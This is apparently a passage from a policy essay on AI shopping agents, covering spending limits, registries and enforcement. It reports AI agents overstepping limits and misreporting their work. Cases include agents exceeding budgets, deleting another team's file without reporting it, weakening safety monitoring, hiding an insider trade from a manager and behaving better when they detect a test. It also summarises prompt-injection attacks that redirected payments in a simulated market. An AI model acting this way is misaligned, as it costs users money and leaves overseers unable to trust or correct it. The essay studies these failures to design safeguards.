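Cryptocurrency is the most likely of these. Any person or program can create a wallet without a bank's permission, and nobody can normally reverse a payment. An agent could earn cryptocurrency by working online and spend it on computing power from a seller who doesn't ask about the buyer.

Governments still have some control over cryptocurrency payments. Many countries require the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money to identify their customers, and the issuers of some tokens tied to the dollar can freeze them. These measures work against an operator who wants to turn the profits into ordinary money, but much less well against an agent that both earns and spends in cryptocurrency.

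The translation agency that accepted a $400 deposit in cryptocurrency was the only party in a position to check who the customer was. It could have refused the order until the customer gave a name, but a small business that needs work has a reason not to ask too many questions. Arbel and colleagues see this as the weakness of voluntary checks.

Hadfield and colleagues think extending banks' identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous. As a starting point, they suggest that AI companies could train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This seems cheap and worth doing for agents that run on a large provider's models. It would not stop a determined operator, because users can remove safeguards from openly released models. Arbel and colleagues point to one from OpenAI that has lost most of its safeguards this way.

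An operator could also register the agent in a country that checks very little. Shipowners have done this with ships for decades, registering them in places such as Panama and Liberia wherever the owners live. Ports responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves, and European authorities publish a ranking of the countries of registration based on the results. Governments could grade agent registries in the same way, and banks and cloud companies could refuse codes issued by the worst ones.

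Supporters of Delaware's draft law warn in Fortune (2026) that without a legal home in the United States, agents' business will move "offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure". This is plausible for operators who want to trade lawfully and would value Delaware's courts and limited liability. A legal home is much less likely to attract fraudsters, because they would have to disclose an owner and open their records to audit.

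The comparison with ships is also limited because a port can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, while an agent abroad can send requests to an American retailer's website without stopping anywhere for inspection. Domestic checks are most effective when the operator wants something that only supervised companies can provide, such as a dollar bank account. An operator who only wants to copy a retailer's prices, and doesn't care whether the site stays up, may need nothing from those companies.

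## Whether agents keep to the terms and limits they are given

An agent can pay $900 for a television despite a $600 limit, even if someone has registered it, signed every agreement and posted a bond. The terms may settle who owes the extra $300, but they don't prevent the purchase. A limit prevents a loss only if the agent follows it or something stops the agent from exceeding it.

Researchers have tested how often agents follow such limits, mostly in simulated shops and often with models that are now one or two generations old. The older results probably understate how well today's best agents comply, but agents still failed frequently in several tests from 2026.

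### Buyers and their budgets

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which agents shopping for a mobile phone exceeded the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. It also says buyer agents routinely disclosed their budgets despite instructions not to. The firm doesn't name the study, but it is almost certainly *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports milder results than the firm describes.

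Zhu and colleagues had nine language models bargain over 50 products drawn from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, at five budgets per product, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. Buyers were told to get the lowest price they could and to reject any offer above the budget. The rate at which buyers broke the budget rule ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. GPT-3.5 had the second-highest rate, 6.25%, and the simple average of the nine rates is 3.7%.

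The 10% figure therefore describes the weakest model better than agents in general. All the violations came from the three budgets below the retail price. If the published rates give each budget equal weight, Qwen's rate at those three was about 20%, which may be where the law firm's second figure comes from.

The secrecy instruction was also looser than the law firm's account suggests, because Zhu and colleagues told buyers not to reveal the budget "unless necessary". They give sample dialogues in which buyers revealed it, but don't report how often this happened. GPT-4o estimated the sellers' costs and decided when the two sides had reached a deal, so some of the errors may be GPT-4o's. All nine models in the study are now old.

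*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks that involved assembling a basket of goods within a budget, using coupons. Agents kept to a stated maximum in 85% of their answers and to an explicit range in 87%. When the user asked them to spend "around" a certain amount, only 49% of the baskets were close enough, and the others often cost too little. The test judged proposed baskets, not completed payments, and coupons make the arithmetic harder than it is for a single television. Even so, a 15% failure rate is far too high for a spending limit that must not be broken.

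### Keeping the limit from the seller

An agent can stay within the budget and still cost the user money by revealing it. In some of the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller asked for the buyer's budget early, the buyer's agent gave it, and the seller raised the price towards that figure. Some agents paid more than the list price.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses a simulation to measure how much a buyer loses by disclosing its private limit. Its most careful buyer, a program that follows fixed rules, obtained on average 70% of the gain available to it. When the designers added one sentence in which the program stated its limit, and changed nothing else, every deal closed at exactly that limit and the gain fell to zero. This is the loss against a counterparty that fully exploits the disclosure, and the result doesn't show how often language models disclose their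 limits.

A rule against stating the customer's spending limit may not stop an agent from revealing it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists clues a seller could use to infer the limit, including how quickly the agent replies and how large its concessions are. An agent that raises its offer by $50, then $20, then $5 is probably near its maximum. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that a description of the customer can also affect what the agent says to a seller, even if nobody has given the agent a dollar figure.

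The safest way to keep a spending limit secret is to withhold it from the agent and give it only to the bank or wallet that approves the payment. The agent then can't tell a seller the limit. It might also bargain harder, since Zhu and colleagues found that buyers obtained discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. However, an agent that doesn't know the limit could waste time on products that exceed it, and a seller that saw a payment refused at $620 and accepted at $600 would learn roughly where the limit was.

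### Text that steers the agent

Sellers can also influence an agent through what they write. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, and let some businesses try to manipulate the customers. Their methods ranged from fake awards to prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent reads. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them. Prompt injection made GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models send all their payments to the dishonest business. The models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast seller could beat a better one without deception.

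Legal terms would do little to prevent some of this influence. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues asked models to choose products on a mock shopping site and varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. A product's position on the page affected the models' choices, and small changes to its description could substantially increase sales. A seller can rewrite an honest description to appeal to AI buyers without breaking a contract, and an agent that picks the product may have followed all its instructions.

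Buyers can steer sellers' agents too. Gilbert + Tobin describe a customer who told a car dealer's chatbot to treat every offer as binding, then offered $1 for a new car, which the chatbot accepted. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It announced that it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days. The experiment involved real money but only one shop, whose customers enjoyed testing the agent.

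Newer models resist planted instructions better, but their resistance varies. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, found Google's latest Gemini models among the most resistant. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL apparently succeeded 94.3% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts.

Software around the model can help more than the model's own resistance. An earlier design, CaMeL, fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, so a web page can supply facts but not new instructions. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that a version for groups of agents blocked every attack in one benchmark. In another, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each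 agent separately. This kind of protection should stop instructions on a shop's page from making the agent buy gift cards, but it can't prevent the page from falsely describing a television as suitable for games.

### Agents that cheat on tasks

The most up-to-date comparison of cheating between models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

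In Gray Swan's public tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst results were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

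Cheating on a test differs from breaking a contract. A test has a hidden purpose that the agent is supposed to respect, and usually nobody has been promised anything. A seller's agent can break a contract without cheating, by delivering late. The two are most alike when a program decides whether someone gets paid. An agent that uploads six empty files because the payment program only counts files has cheated in Gray Swan's sense and would also have breached the translation contract.

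Cheating rates also vary greatly with the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a test by METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The tracker's averages are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a shopping agent will misbehave.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to testing obedience to terms, because it counted an action as cheating if the agent left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. In its cyberattack exercises, all five models cheated at least sometimes without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the models were asked about it afterwards, less than half of their answers described the behaviour as wrong. AISI used another AI model to find the violations and treats its rates as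 lower bounds.

Some of these agents had evidently processed the rule they broke. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a prohibited action and then carrying it out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognising the rules but making exceptions to them. Clearer drafting would not have helped in those cases. Ambiguity did matter in two cases OpenAI described in October 2026, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

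Agents may do well on tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, which it took 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a few days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a shop or insurer would learn more from an agent's records in real transactions than from its score on a public test.

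### Applying written terms

Even an agent instructed to comply with terms has to work out what they require. *τ-bench*, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, gave agents an airline's or a shop's written policy and had them deal with simulated customers who wanted refunds or changes. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and when it tried a shop task eight times, it succeeded on all eight less than a quarter of the time. Later models do much better on such tests, but the tests still use short policies written for the purpose rather than a real shop's full terms.

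Agents that read terms more closely can also find ways around them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test in which an airline's policy did not allow changes to the cheapest tickets, so the expected answer was to refuse the customer's request. The model noticed that the policy allowed upgrades to a better cabin, where passengers could change flights, and proposed upgrading the ticket first. The customer would be pleased and a court would probably accept the change as within the policy, but the airline might want to rewrite its terms. Agents that can process every clause in a second will find many such gaps, including some that favour the other side.

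### Whether penalties change behaviour

Contracts also rely on consequences for breaking them. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to make money and received an illegal insider tip. It usually made the trade and hid the reason from its manager, but did so less often when the prompt described a high risk of getting caught. This fits deterrence theory, but the model is old, the penalty was only described in a prompt, and the agent had no money to lose.

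The largest recent study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), found less encouraging results for a milder sanction, rejecting the cheating submission. It covered 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection.

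Vaid's results don't refute the argument that AIs will protect resources they need, because having work rejected is different from being fined for it. But they do suggest a problem for agents that share records. If one purchasing agent finds a way around a supplier's terms and the supplier cancels the order, other agents may learn the trick from the record of the attempt. Companies might be better off keeping such attempts out of the shared record.

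### Training agents to obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the user. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the argument, starting from the law of agency, which developed on the assumption that human agents have their own duty to obey the law and answer for their own violations. That duty prevents principals from profiting by having someone else do the harm. A sales manager ordered to lie about a car's accident history, for example, may refuse, partly from fear of prosecution. Software has no such duty or fear, so replacing the manager with an AI agent removes a check on illegal orders, which training the agent to refuse them would restore.

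Training agents to obey the law could protect people who never accepted any terms. An agent trained not to break into computers would presumably stay out of Hugging Face's systems even if nobody had signed an agreement. This training is much less useful for enforcing ordinary contract terms, because breaking a contract is usually not a crime and the law often lets a party walk away from a deal and pay compensation. An agent could obey every statute and still refuse to pay a restocking fee, unless its designers also trained it to keep promises.

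*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the objection that obeying laws written for people may not be enough when software acts much faster and at a much larger scale. For example, 10,000 agents that each check a price 20 times can take down a small retailer's site, even though one shopper doing the same harms nobody.

Agents may not know the law. In the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic's shopkeeping agents were ready to sign a contract for a large quantity of onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The agents had shown no sign of wanting to break the law, and they dropped the plan. An agent that sells in 30 countries would need to apply many such laws correctly and know when to ask a lawyer.

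### Instructions, caps and damages compared

A user can tell the agent about a limit, have a separate program or company enforce it, or rely on claiming damages if the agent breaks it. When software can check a limit by counting, the evidence clearly favours enforcing it outside the agent.

*Token Budgets* (2026) tested ways of keeping agents' computing costs within a budget. A program that checked each request against the remaining budget before sending it allowed no overspending in 90 runs. Limiting the number of steps an agent may take, a common alternative, let spending reach 118% to 881% of the budget. Another tool enforced a budget but received the cost of each request only after it had finished, so it could block only the next one. The principle carries over easily from computing costs to purchases. A spending cap should be checked before each payment, as a bank already does when it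 checks a signed mandate before releasing the money.

Suppose an office's agents make 1,000 purchases a month and go $100 over the limit in 4% of them. If the office relied on instructions alone, it would go $4,000 over budget each month, in 40 orders that are each too small to sue over. A spending cap would stop all 40. It would also block a $598 television with a $9 delivery charge when the limit was $600, so someone would have to handle exceptions. Because the cap checks only the price, it would still approve a $590 television that handles games badly.

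Damages have little direct effect on the agent, but they could influence whoever chooses it. If a provider had to pay $50 for each task on which its agent cheated, and Gray Swan's rates carried over to paid work, the provider would owe $4,000 over 10,000 tasks with GPT-6.2 Astra and $40,000 with Gemini 4 Neon. It would then have a good reason to pay more for the model that cheats less. Nobody has yet tested whether the rates carry over.

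| Term | Instruction to the agent | Control outside the agent | Damages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $600 | Fails too often to rely on | Best choice, if it checks before payment and counts all copies together | Too slow and costly for small sums |
| Send no more than 100 requests an hour | Useful, but easy to exceed when many agents run at once | Best choice, enforced by the provider | Needed when the provider sets no cap |
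| Keep the budget secret | Weak against a persistent seller | Withhold the figure from the agent | Hard to prove what the disclosure cost |
| Buy a television that works well with a games console | Needed, with a question to the user when the request is unclear | Can check listed features only | Possible against a provider that was careless |
| Correct errors in a manual for a year | The agent may no longer exist | Escrow can hold back part of the fee | Best choice, if the seller can pay |

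Vague terms are still the hardest for agents to keep to, because a spending cap can't enforce them and an agent may misread them. The simplest protection is often for the agent to ask a clarifying question before it buys. Asking "Will you use it for games, and with which console?" would save the user a $90 return, and providers could test for this before release as easily as they test for overspending.
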